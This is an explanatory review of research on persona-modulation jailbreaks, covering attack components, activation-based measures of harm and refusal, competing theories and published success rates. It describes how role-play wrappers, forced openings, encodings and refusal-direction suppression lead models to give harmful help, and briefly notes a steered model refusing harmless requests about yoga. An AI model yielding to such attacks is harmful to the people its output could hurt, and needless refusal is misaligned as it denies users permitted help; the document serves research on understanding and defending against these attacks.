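# Persona-modulation jailbreaks and what they change inside language models

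## What a persona-modulation jailbreak is, and how activations are read

A persona-modulation jailbreak is a prompt that gets harmful output from a safety-trained language model by having it adopt a character likely to comply. The prompt can state the harmful request plainly, since the attack changes which character is supposed to answer it. Researchers study these attacks both by reading the model's answers and by measuring its activations, the numbers it computes while producing those answers. The two kinds of evidence sometimes support different conclusions.

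### From predicting text to declining requests

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, they adjust a network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then produced what look like scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

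Post-training, the second stage, usually begins by training the model on requests paired with suitable answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically follows. People choose the better of two answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, and they then tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Much of safety training also happens during post-training. The model learns to decline requests for harmful help, and a reply that does so is called a refusal.

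*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training in terms of characters. Pre-training leaves a model able to play many characters, because predicting text includes predicting what a given speaker would say next. Post-training then teaches it to play one of them, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. A persona is the character a model speaks as, which shows in how it describes itself and what it is willing to do. The Assistant persona is the default. This description of training doesn't establish how firmly a model keeps to the default, or whether a model under attack has really left it.

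A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer the model would ordinarily refuse. Early studies often counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but an answer without those phrases may be rambling, evasive or harmless, so a fall in refusals does not necessarily mean that more answers are harmful. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) therefore sorts answers into refusal, harmful compliance (the answer provides the harmful content requested) and everything else.

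### The attack and its neighbours

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues introduced the term "persona-modulation attack" in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (November 2023). They defined it as steering a model into a specific personality that is likely to comply with harmful instructions. They credited persona modulation itself to earlier work from the same year, including a study by Deshpande and colleagues that got models to produce toxic text by assigning them the personas of famous people. Shah and colleagues extended this to arbitrary personas, which an attacker picks to suit the kind of harm wanted, and found that it steeply raised the rate of harmful answers. The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker needs only to send prompts and read replies. A model that has taken on a character may also keep it for the rest of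 the conversation, so the attack can last beyond a single exchange.

Other jailbreaks use different methods to get the model to comply. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, placed after the request, that a search procedure adjusts until the model starts to accept the request. The string doesn't have to make sense to a human reader, and it doesn't give the model a character to play. Persuasion rephrases the request to make it more convincing but leaves the model in its usual role. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests both methods and a third, prewritten templates into which an attacker inserts the request. Persona attacks often use templates, but a template can work without a persona, so results for "template jailbreaks" apply only partly to persona modulation.

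Persona modulation is most easily confused with changing the model's picture of the user, because "you are a nurse" and "I am a nurse" differ so little as prompts. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the *system persona*, the character the model adopts, from the *user persona*, the model's estimate of who is talking to it. In experiments on Llama 2 13B Chat, the user persona had a large effect on whether the model answered dangerous queries. The model answered them more often when the researchers shifted its internal state towards an altruistic user than towards a selfish one. Claiming good qualities in the prompt mostly failed to have this effect, and of the pro-social personas they tried, only "curious" significantly raised the response rate. These results concern the user persona and do not by themselves show that a model's own character has changed.

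Real attacks also combine several elements. Chowdhury and colleagues use "roleplay wrapper" for the text around a request that supplies a persona, a scenario and instructions about how to respond. If a wrapper gets a harmful answer, the cause may be the persona, the scenario, the demand for a certain output format, or some combination. An experimenter has to add and remove the parts separately to find out. Studies that test only complete wrappers can show that role-play jailbreaks work, but they are weak evidence about how much the persona contributes.

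Developers don't train models to refuse all role-play, mostly because people want it. Lambert's textbook introduces system prompts (instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation) with the example of a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate, and developers train some models specifically to play assigned roles. Lu and colleagues note that some of the non-Assistant personas they tested are harmless. Refusing all role-play would block these uses along with the attacks, so Chowdhury and colleagues aim for safeguards that preserve useful role-play. The problem is to let a persona change the style of an answer without changing the model's limits on harmful help.

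### What there is to read inside a model

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a list of numbers. In the Qwen 2.5 family, for example, the list has 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the tokens up to and including the current one, and a small network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ on entering layer $l$, and leaving out some technical details:

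$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

This running sum is called the residual stream, and researchers in this area usually use "activation" to mean its value for one token at one layer. The model converts the vector from the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

The token position at which activations are read matters as much as the layer. Before a chat model processes a conversation, software puts it into a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark which text comes from the system, the user and the assistant. After the user's message, a few template tokens close it and open the assistant's turn. This layout gives two positions for reading activations. The request position covers the tokens of the user's request, or just the last of them. The assistant-start position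 covers the template tokens after the request, which are the last tokens the model processes before it answers. Zhao and colleagues read one token at each position, while Chowdhury and colleagues average over all the tokens in each span.

Both points can carry information about the whole request, but not necessarily the same information. Zhao and colleagues found that three open models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the closing template tokens are missing, which suggests that much of the refusal forms at those tokens. Tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a persona placed before the request can affect activations at both points, but response instructions placed after the request cannot affect those at the request. An unchanged reading at the request would therefore be unsurprising if the important part of the wrapper came after it.

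### Turning activations into measurements

The thousands of numbers per token are hard to interpret on their own. Researchers usually start by computing a *difference in means*. They run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a vector along which the property varies.

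For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and that harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless requests average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the unit vector (1, 0). If a new request produces the activation (2.5, 4), its projection, meaning how far it lies along this direction, is the dot product with the unit vector: 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5. The harmless mean projects to 1 and the harmful mean to 3, so the new request is closer to the harmful mean. The activation's second number doesn't affect the projection, even when it is far from the average.

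A projection is only as good as the comparison behind it. If the harmful prompts are mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the difference in means will contain some weapons-versus-cooking along with any harmfulness. To reduce this, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote for each harmful request a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They then ask how much of the harmful–benign contrast survives role-play. Call the contrast without the wrapper $r$ and the contrast with it $\delta$. Their score is essentially

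$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\|r\|^2}$$

where the numerator is a dot product and the denominator the squared length of $r$. A score near one means that the contrast is about as strong as before along its original direction. In the invented example, if role-play changed the contrast from (2, 0) to (0.5, 1), the score would be 1/4 = 0.25. The new contrast is still more than half as long as the old one, but most of it now points elsewhere. A low score can therefore mean that a distinction has faded or that it has turned.

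A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Zhao and colleagues use a very simple one. They average the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, do the same for harmless requests that it accepted, and assign a new activation to whichever average it resembles more by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors. In the toy example, the activation (2.5, 4) has a cosine similarity of about 0.77 to the harmful mean and 0.97 to the harmless one, so this rule classifies it as harmless, although the projection put it on the harmful side. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the large second coordinate changes the angle without affecting the projection. With real activations the two methods may well agree most of the time, but a claim that a model "represents" a request as harmful always depends on the choice of method.

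Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it when it answers. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations during a run and watching how the behaviour changes. In the toy case, adding (2, 0) to a typical harmless state (1, 1) moves it to the harmful mean. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the direction has some causal influence on refusal. However, strong steering can degrade the output generally, and it may push activations to values that no actual prompt would produce.

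Activation replacement, also called patching, stays closer to states that the model produces itself. An experimenter runs the same request with and without a persona, copies the activations at some position from one run into the other, and lets the model continue. If inserting activations from the persona-free run restores a refusal, the activations they replaced carried at least part of the persona's effect. The method transfers everything in the copied activations at once, so it is better at finding where an effect passes through the model than at identifying which property is responsible.

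### The refusal direction and its revision

The best-known use of these tools is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They then chose the difference that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least. Suppressing this refusal direction made the models comply with harmful requests they otherwise refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

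A single direction was enough in all 13 models, even on instructions that weren't used to choose it. This is more striking than the strength of the chosen vector's effect, since the selection step looks for a vector with a strong effect. The finding gave later jailbreak studies an obvious quantity to track, since they could test whether the projection on the refusal direction falls when role-play stops a refusal.

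Although one direction can be enough to control refusal, later work found that it is not the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all mixtures of a few basis directions with no negative weights. Vectors sampled from inside these cones also influenced refusal.

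Several directions might still reflect one mechanism. Choosing directions at right angles does not rule this out. At a single layer, removing one leaves the projection on the other untouched, but later layers mix the information again. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that interfering with one direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, *representational independence*, which requires that suppressing either direction leave the expression of the other unchanged across the layers. Several refusal directions passed it. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that optimising all the directions towards the same target answers may have limited the variety they could find, and that other regions affecting refusal may remain undiscovered.

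Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a partial reconciliation. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which covered harmful requests as well as requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or wrongly refused. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect on the refusal rate, for both harmful and benign requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the form of the refusal, which ranged from citing a policy to asking for missing context. Steering can therefore make it look as if a single direction controls refusal, even when the model represents refusal in a more complicated way.

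This limits what one measurement can establish about persona-modulation jailbreaks. A lower projection on one refusal direction during role-play shows that one component of refusal has weakened, but other components may be intact. The model may also still register the request as harmful, for which Zhao and colleagues identify a separate direction, and it may still be in the Assistant persona, which Lu and colleagues measure with another direction, the Assistant Axis.

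## Theories of why playing a character weakens refusal

Researchers have offered four main explanations of why a persona can stop a refusal:

- Persona selection: the model switches to a different character, and harmlessness was a trait of the old one.
- Recognition without refusal: the model still registers the harm, but this no longer leads it to decline.
- Reframing: the role or story around the request makes the request itself look less harmful.
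- Competing objectives: the model's training to follow instructions outweighs its safety training, and the persona adds little.

All four lead to more harmful compliance, so the answers to a single prompt can't separate them.

### Persona selection

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described an early version of this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by giving it a short description of a character and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the conversation with whatever that character would plausibly say. Because the description is short and the conversation keeps growing, a user can extend or overwrite the character until the model is playing a part its designers never intended. The training text includes novels, screenplays and biographies, which give the model many characters to play.

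Shanahan and colleagues think that the conversation so far narrows the range of characters a model might be playing, but that the model doesn't commit to a single one in advance. They compare it to a chatbot that has to "think of" an object in a game of twenty questions. If the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On this view, the model has no real personality for a jailbreak to expose. However, they were writing mainly about base models, and they say little about how firmly safety training fixes the default character.

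*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to models after post-training, and credits it to earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues. In the more formal account in the forum version of the post, pre-training gives a model a distribution over characters, and post-training shifts that distribution. Each training example acts as evidence, adding weight to characters who would have given the desired answer and reducing the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again.

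One way to write this is as a weighted average over characters $c$, for a request $q$ in a context $k$:

$$P(\text{comply} \mid q, k) = \sum_c P(c \mid k)\, P(\text{comply} \mid c, q)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant complies with 1% of harmful requests and a criminal character complies with 80%. If the Assistant has a weight of 98% and the criminal has 2%, the model complies about 2.6% of the time. A role-play prompt that raises the criminal's weight to 70% raises compliance to about 56%, even though each character's own compliance rate stays the same.

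This explanation assumes that refusal belongs to the Assistant rather than to the model as a whole, and that a prompt can be strong enough evidence to outweigh post-training. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models portray villains less faithfully than good characters, especially deceitful, manipulative or selfish ones, and attributes this to a conflict with safety training. Some of the Assistant's harmlessness may therefore carry over into other roles, which complicates the first assumption. But this is only indirect evidence about refusal, because a model can portray a villain unconvincingly and still give harmful instructions.

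It is also unclear how much the new character must differ from the Assistant. Many-shot jailbreaks fill a prompt with examples of the Assistant complying, which the forum version of *the persona selection model* treats as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. The model could then keep the Assistant's name and manner and lose only its limits. Marks and colleagues doubt, however, that an optimised suffix makes a compliant Assistant more plausible. They think such suffixes exploit something like a bug, so the model still simulates the Assistant but does it badly, and they compare this to getting a story's author drunk.

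### Recognition without refusal

Role-play might weaken a model's refusal without changing its harm signal, so the model registers that a request is harmful and answers it anyway. This requires the model to represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues argue. They find harmfulness mainly at the position of the request and refusal mainly at the position where the assistant's turn starts.

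Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between the two the *safety relay*. They also cite Qin and colleagues (2026), who observed models complying with harmful requests in role-play even when their written reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. Written reasoning doesn't directly show a model's internal state, but these cases are hard to explain if the role-play had made the requests look harmless.

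This explanation describes where refusal fails but not why. Something in the prompt must still weaken the link, and a new character or a strong instruction could do so.

### Reframing

*Foot In The Door* (2024), which approaches jailbreaks through human psychology, distinguishes two kinds of attack. Some change the model's "self-perception", for example by giving it a role, and others change its perception of the question, for example by presenting a malicious question as a scientific problem. If the reframing theory is right, roles often work by changing the model's perception of the question too.

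This explanation is more plausible for some roles than for others. *Foot In The Door* separates illegal roles, which have no moral constraints, from legal ones such as police officers and detectives. A detective has a legitimate reason to discuss how a crime works, so the role may make the question seem more acceptable. Persona selection seems a more natural explanation for characters with no morals, since they provide no such reason.

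Some earlier research on refusal assumed a version of reframing. According to Zhao and colleagues, previous studies often assumed that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, and one interpreted suppressing this direction as making the model think the input was harmless. Under that assumption, a weaker refusal signal always means the model perceives less harm, so a model could not recognize harm without refusing. To test whether it can, an experiment has to measure perceived harm and refusal separately.

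### Competing objectives

Developers train chat models to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue that a prompt can make these goals conflict, so that any refusal breaks an instruction or is an unlikely continuation of the text. Their simplest example is a prompt that tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Models learn to follow harmless instructions like this one, and a refusal is unlikely to come after an agreeable opening. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers.

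They apply the same analysis to a well-known role-play jailbreak in which ChatGPT plays a character called DAN. On their reading, the prompt exploits instruction-following by giving dense instructions for playing DAN, and text prediction by fixing how the answer begins. They attribute no particular effect to the character, though they don't claim it is irrelevant. The stronger claim, that the persona adds little, extends their view.

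Wei and colleagues' second hypothesis is *mismatched generalization*. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training does, so a model can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse. Their main example is a request written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. An elaborate fictional scenario could be a milder case. If safety training mostly taught a model to refuse in ordinary conversations, the model might be less likely to refuse when it recognises harm inside a story.

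*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pair of hypotheses prominent but notes that researchers still have a poor understanding of why safeguards fail. Its example of competing objectives is a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question, which fits reframing at least as well. The term "competing objectives" is therefore fairly loose. It leads to distinct predictions only if it means that safety training responds to the request but is outweighed by other objectives.

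### What each explanation predicts

In the forum comments on *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that the theory is flexible enough to fit results that are already known. The reader's example was the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so the reader argued that persona selection could have explained the opposite result equally well. A co-author of the post replied that the code in question looked malicious, and pointed to another case, in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to answer as if it were the 19th century. The reader conceded that this case was harder to explain away, but still thought surprising predictions made in advance would be worth much more.

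The predictions below follow from the premises above, though proponents might dispute some of them.

The most direct test of persona selection is to measure where the model's activations lie along the persona directions, the directions in activation space along which characters differ. Persona selection predicts that the activations move away from the default Assistant and towards a character who would comply. Distance from the Assistant isn't enough, since a pirate character may be far from it and still refuse to help with a crime. The other explanations allow such movement, because speaking as a pirate changes what the model is doing, but they don't need it to explain compliance.

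The harm signal at the request position distinguishes reframing from the other theories. If reframing is correct, the signal should weaken. Recognition without refusal and competing objectives, in the narrow sense, both predict that it stays close to its level without the wrapper. Persona selection doesn't strictly predict either result, but its simplest version also leaves the signal intact, since a criminal can know that a crime is harmful. An intact signal counts against reframing only if the framing came before the request.

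The refusal signal at the assistant-start position is the least useful measurement for telling the four explanations apart, because all of them are compatible with a drop in that signal. The competing-objectives explanation is also compatible with a signal that stays strong but is outweighed by a stronger push to begin the answer as instructed.

The remaining test is to delete the persona and keep everything else. If persona selection explains the weakened refusal, refusal should largely return, unless the scenario still implies a compliant character. If competing objectives explain it, refusal should change little while the response instructions remain. If reframing explains it, the result should depend on whether the persona or the scenario made the request look acceptable.

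| Explanation | Position on persona directions | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal at assistant start | Removing only the persona text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Moves towards a compliant character | Probably intact | Falls | Refusal largely returns, unless the rest implies the character |
| Recognition without refusal | No fixed prediction | Intact | Falls | Depends on what weakened the link |
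| Reframing | Need not move | Falls, if the framing comes first | Falls | Refusal returns only if the persona supplied the excuse |
| Competing objectives | Need not move | Intact | Falls, or stays and loses | Little change while the instructions remain |

Deleting one part of a wrapper can understate that part's effect, because the remaining parts may substitute for it. Suppose a model complies 5% of the time with neither persona nor scenario, 60% with either one alone and 65% with both. Deleting the persona from the full wrapper lowers compliance by only 5 points, but adding it to the bare request raises compliance by 55. Chowdhury and colleagues address this by testing all eight combinations of persona, scenario and a suffix of task and output instructions, without changing the wording or order of the parts they keep. Their persona segment also describes the assignment, so deleting it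 removes slightly more than the character.

### Which explanations can hold together

If a model recognizes a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, both persona selection and competing objectives remain possible explanations. Playing a character who understands the harm and doesn't care would leave the harm signal intact and the refusal signal weak, and an instruction that overrides safety training could do the same. The pattern is evidence against reframing for those requests in that model, although reframing could still explain other attacks, or part of the effect if the harm signal falls somewhat.

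Persona selection and competing objectives overlap too, since "play this character" is an instruction, and the model may select the character by following it. The two theories differ on whether it matters who the character is. An experimenter could test this by replacing the compliant character with one who would refuse, or with equally demanding instructions that involve no character, without changing the rest of the prompt. If compliance hardly changes, that would favor competing objectives.

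Forced openings are less useful for distinguishing persona selection from competing objectives, because both theories can explain why the opening matters. In discussing optimised suffixes, Marks and colleagues argue that once an answer starts compliantly, the model infers that the Assistant is probably complying and carries on.

### Testing whether the model takes itself to be someone else

If persona selection means that the model takes itself to be someone else, testing it requires an operational definition, a stated measurement that would count as a change of identity. The model's own statements are not enough, because a model playing a detective will say that it is a detective whatever is happening inside. On Shanahan and colleagues' view, there is also no true self to compare the detective with. Marks and colleagues add that one persona might be acting another. A harmless Assistant faithfully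 acting a criminal would give the same answers as a criminal. There are at least three candidate measurements.

*Self-description* is the easiest to check. Lu and colleagues asked models questions such as "Who are you?". When they collected examples of roles, they also had another model judge whether each answer fully took on the role without mentioning being an AI, or showed some of the role's attributes while still identifying as an AI. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked about the character's name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in their life, sampling five answers to each question. However, a model can pass these tests just by following the instruction to stay in character.

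A model's position on persona directions is measured from its activations, so it doesn't depend on what the model claims to be. The two can differ; Lu and colleagues observed that models often take on roles such as lawyer while still calling themselves language models. But researchers compute these directions from answers given in character, so they may reflect a character's way of talking as well as its values.

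*Changed beliefs* is a more demanding standard. Sturgeon and colleagues gave models historical characters and compared statements the character would have accepted with statements the character would have rejected, all of them false today. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They used probes to test whether the model's internal representation of truth had shifted, and checked whether the model defended such claims when challenged and reasoned from them afterwards. They use "belief" as shorthand for these results and acknowledge that the probes may partly track something else, such as how coherent or likely a statement is. They follow the philosopher David Chalmers in distinguishing a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it.

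Persona selection can explain a jailbreak even if the model's beliefs don't change. The Assistant and a criminal could agree on every fact, including that the request is harmful, and differ only in what they are willing to do. Stable factual beliefs under role-play therefore don't rule out a change of character that affects refusal. Measuring the model's position on the persona directions is a more relevant test, provided that this position predicts compliance and not just a change of voice.

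## Experiments that look only at the model's answers

The simplest way to study a persona attack is to ask a model the same questions with and without the attack and grade the answers. This requires no access to activations, so researchers can test commercial models as well as open ones. Most published success rates come from experiments like this, and these rates depend heavily on which questions are asked and how the answers are graded.

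### Personas written by a language model

In the 2023 study that named the attack, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4 write the persona instructions. They listed 43 categories of content that developers prohibit, such as disinformation and malware, and used one question for each. GPT-4 wrote 15 persona prompts per question, and the researchers sampled three answers to each prompt, for a total of 1,935 per model. For comparison, they sampled 20 answers to each question without a persona. These automated attacks were quick and cheap to produce in bulk but less effective than attacks refined by a person.

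Harmful answers from GPT-4 rose from 0.23% to 42.5%. The same prompts also worked on two models that had no part in writing them. Claude 2 went from 1.4% to 61.0%, and Vicuna-33B, an open-weight model, went from 0.23% to 35.9%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the persona results for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but its abstract and results table agree.)

Shah and colleagues describe the rise for GPT-4 as 185-fold. This ratio is fragile because 0.23% of the 860 answers without a persona is only two answers, and two more would have halved the ratio. The rise of 42 percentage points is a better summary. All the answers come from 43 questions, though, so they amount to far fewer than 1,935 independent tests.

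Claude 2's high rate contrasts with an earlier result from Zou and colleagues, whose best optimised suffixes worked on GPT-4 46.9% of the time but on Claude 2 only 2.1% of the time. They suspected that this gap came less from Claude 2's robustness than from developing the suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model other than GPT-4. The persona results support that suspicion. However, Claude 2 did not accept system prompts, so Shah and colleagues put its personas in the user's message, which may explain some of the difference between models.

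Rates also varied widely between categories. Averaged over the three models, they ranged from 96% for promoting xenophobia to zero for promoting cannibalism, with spreading malware at 10%. The questions may explain much of this variation. GPT-4 wrote them too, and its safeguards kept it from writing very explicit ones. For example, the question for the genocide category asked for the model's thoughts on population control.

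A chatbot can answer a question like that harmlessly instead of refusing, so a harmful rate of 0.23% without a persona doesn't imply a refusal rate near 100%. Shah and colleagues don't report how often the models refused without a persona. For the milder questions, the persona may have turned a harmless answer into a harmful one rather than overcoming a refusal.

### How reliable the grader was

GPT-4 also judged whether each answer contained harmful content of the relevant kind. To check its judgments, Shah and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, 120 as harmful and 180 as harmless. According to these labels, 91% of the answers GPT-4 flagged were harmful (its precision), but it flagged only 66% of the harmful answers (its recall).

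If these error rates apply to GPT-4's persona answers, about 59% of those answers were actually harmful (42.5% × 0.91 / 0.66). This supports the researchers' view that their figures are probably lower bounds.

But the errors were probably not spread evenly. Going by its precision and recall, the grader wrongly flagged about eight of the 180 harmless answers, or 4%. If it had made this mistake as often on answers without a persona, it would have flagged at least 4% of GPT-4's, but it flagged only 0.23%. So most of the false alarms were probably answers given in character, perhaps because a sinister tone can make harmless content look harmful. This would exaggerate the persona's effect somewhat, but the missed answers matter more.

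### The same attacks on newer models

In 2026, Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions from the same dataset and tested them on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the model received only the question.

These rates are higher than those from 2023, but the two studies used different models, graders and samples of prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that models have become easier to attack. Old persona prompts did still work on open models from 2024 and 2025. Shah and colleagues left the specific prompts out of their paper, so the developers of these models may have had no chance to train against them.

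Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to grade answers on a scale from outright refusal, through related but not useful, to detailed enough for someone to act on. Its grades matched a human evaluator's on 91.6% of 200 samples. Agreement is less informative than precision and recall because it doesn't separate missed harmful answers from false alarms. It also depends on the mix of answers. If 80% of a sample is harmful, a grader that labels every answer harmful will agree with the human 80% of the time. Still, an error rate of around 8% could not plausibly explain a rise from under 5% to over 65%.

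Some of the questions remain mild. One in the tax-evasion category asks how to reduce overhead costs, so the illegal part has to come from the persona. Others, such as a question about ransomware attacks, are plainly harmful without any persona.

In a more direct test of the character's effect, Lu and colleagues had a model play one of 275 roles while answering an unrelated question, then asked it a harmful question in the next turn. Playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel, although the two roles were at a similar distance from the default Assistant in the model's activations. Both prompts asked for role-play, so role-play in general can't explain the difference. This is evidence against the strong form of the competing-objectives explanation, in which the persona adds little.

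### Testing each part of the wrapper

Chowdhury and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B on explicitly harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. They put each request into four role-play wrappers. Without a wrapper, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With a wrapper, average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

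The low end of the first range is doubtful. For three of the four models, the refusal rates come from a program that searches for set phrases. It gave Gemma a refusal rate of 52.7% on plain AdvBench requests, while a language-model judge gave 98.8% in a separate run on about half of the requests. The program probably missed many of Gemma's refusals, which would make the wrappers' effect on Gemma look smaller than it was.

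The comparison is confounded for Llama and the two Qwen models, because their plain requests came with a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and their wrapped requests did not. Leaving out this reminder of the default persona could weaken refusal by itself. Gemma's chat template doesn't allow system messages, so its prompts differed only in the wrapper, and its measured refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%.

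The eight-way experiment, in which Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of the persona, the scenario and the response instructions that follow the request, avoids this confound by treating system messages the same way throughout. The researchers ran it on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, and language-model judges sorted the answers. These are the average results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5:

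| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Response instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and response instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and response instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
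| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The refusal rate falls from 78.0% to 4.4% with the system message unchanged, so the confound can't explain most of the drop in the earlier comparison.

None of the three parts (persona, scenario and response instructions) raises harmful compliance above 27% on its own, but any two together raise it to at least 50%. Averaged over all four models, adding the persona to the other two parts raises harmful compliance by 12.4 points. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the response instructions raises it by 38.4 points, and adding the response instructions to the scenario raises it by 53.7 points.

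These figures understate the persona's relative importance because their baselines differ. The persona is added to a prompt that already works about two-thirds of the time, whereas the other two parts are added to prompts that usually fail. In the three-model results, the persona adds about 4 points by itself, 14 when combined with both other parts, 25 when combined with only the response instructions and 31 when combined with only the scenario.

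A fairer comparison uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each part's contribution over all six orders in which the parts could be added. In the table, the persona accounts for about 15 of the 66 points between the bare request and the full wrapper, the scenario for 24 and the response instructions for 27. The persona contributes least, but still almost a quarter of the effect.

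The parts can also partly replace one another. Without a persona, the scenario adds 35.0 points more when the response instructions are present than when they are absent, but with a persona it adds 9.2 points less. One likely reason is that the persona and scenario together already get harmful answers about half the time, which leaves less for the instructions to add.

### How much depends on the judges

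Sampling error is small in this experiment. The 95% interval for the persona's 12.4 points runs from 10.8 to 14.0. The labels are a bigger concern. Chowdhury and colleagues report no representative human check of them, and the judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain.

The researchers therefore calculated the possible range of each effect if all the uncertain answers and all those in the "other" category could be mislabeled. Adding the scenario to the response instructions would have an effect of at least 9.9 points, and adding the response instructions to the scenario would have an effect of at least 17.9. The persona's effect could be anywhere from a fall of 26.5 points to a rise of 46.3.

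The extremes are unlikely. The lower one would require the judges to overcount harmful answers when the persona was present and undercount them when it was absent. A judge that was too strict or too lenient throughout would make similar errors in both conditions, which would largely cancel. The persona effect is probably positive, but its size is much less certain than the interval of 10.8 to 14.0 suggests.

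### Why the persona seems weaker here

A persona prompt raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers by 42 points in the 2023 study, but a persona by itself raised harmful compliance by about 4 points in the eight-way experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

One is the choice of characters. Shah and colleagues used personas who would probably comply, such as an aggressive propagandist. The eight-way experiment used professionals whose work involves analysing threats or security. These professionals have no obvious reason to help with a crime, so persona selection predicts a small effect. It predicts a larger effect once a scenario supplies a reason, and the effect does grow, from 4 points to 31. But reframing predicts the same increase, so this result doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

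The persona prompts from 2023 also told the model that it must act as the character they described, so some of the 42 points may come from that instruction. Chowdhury and colleagues put most of their instructions in a separate part and measured the effect of that part on its own.

The requests and grading differ too. The 2023 grader counted any harmful content in the relevant category, including bigoted opinions, while the judges in the eight-way experiment counted only concrete help towards a harmful goal. A persona can easily change the opinions in an answer, but instructions for a crime also require knowledge and detail.

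Neither study swapped the willing character for a principled one while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. The comparison of the demon and the angel comes closest, but it didn't vary the scenario or response instructions.

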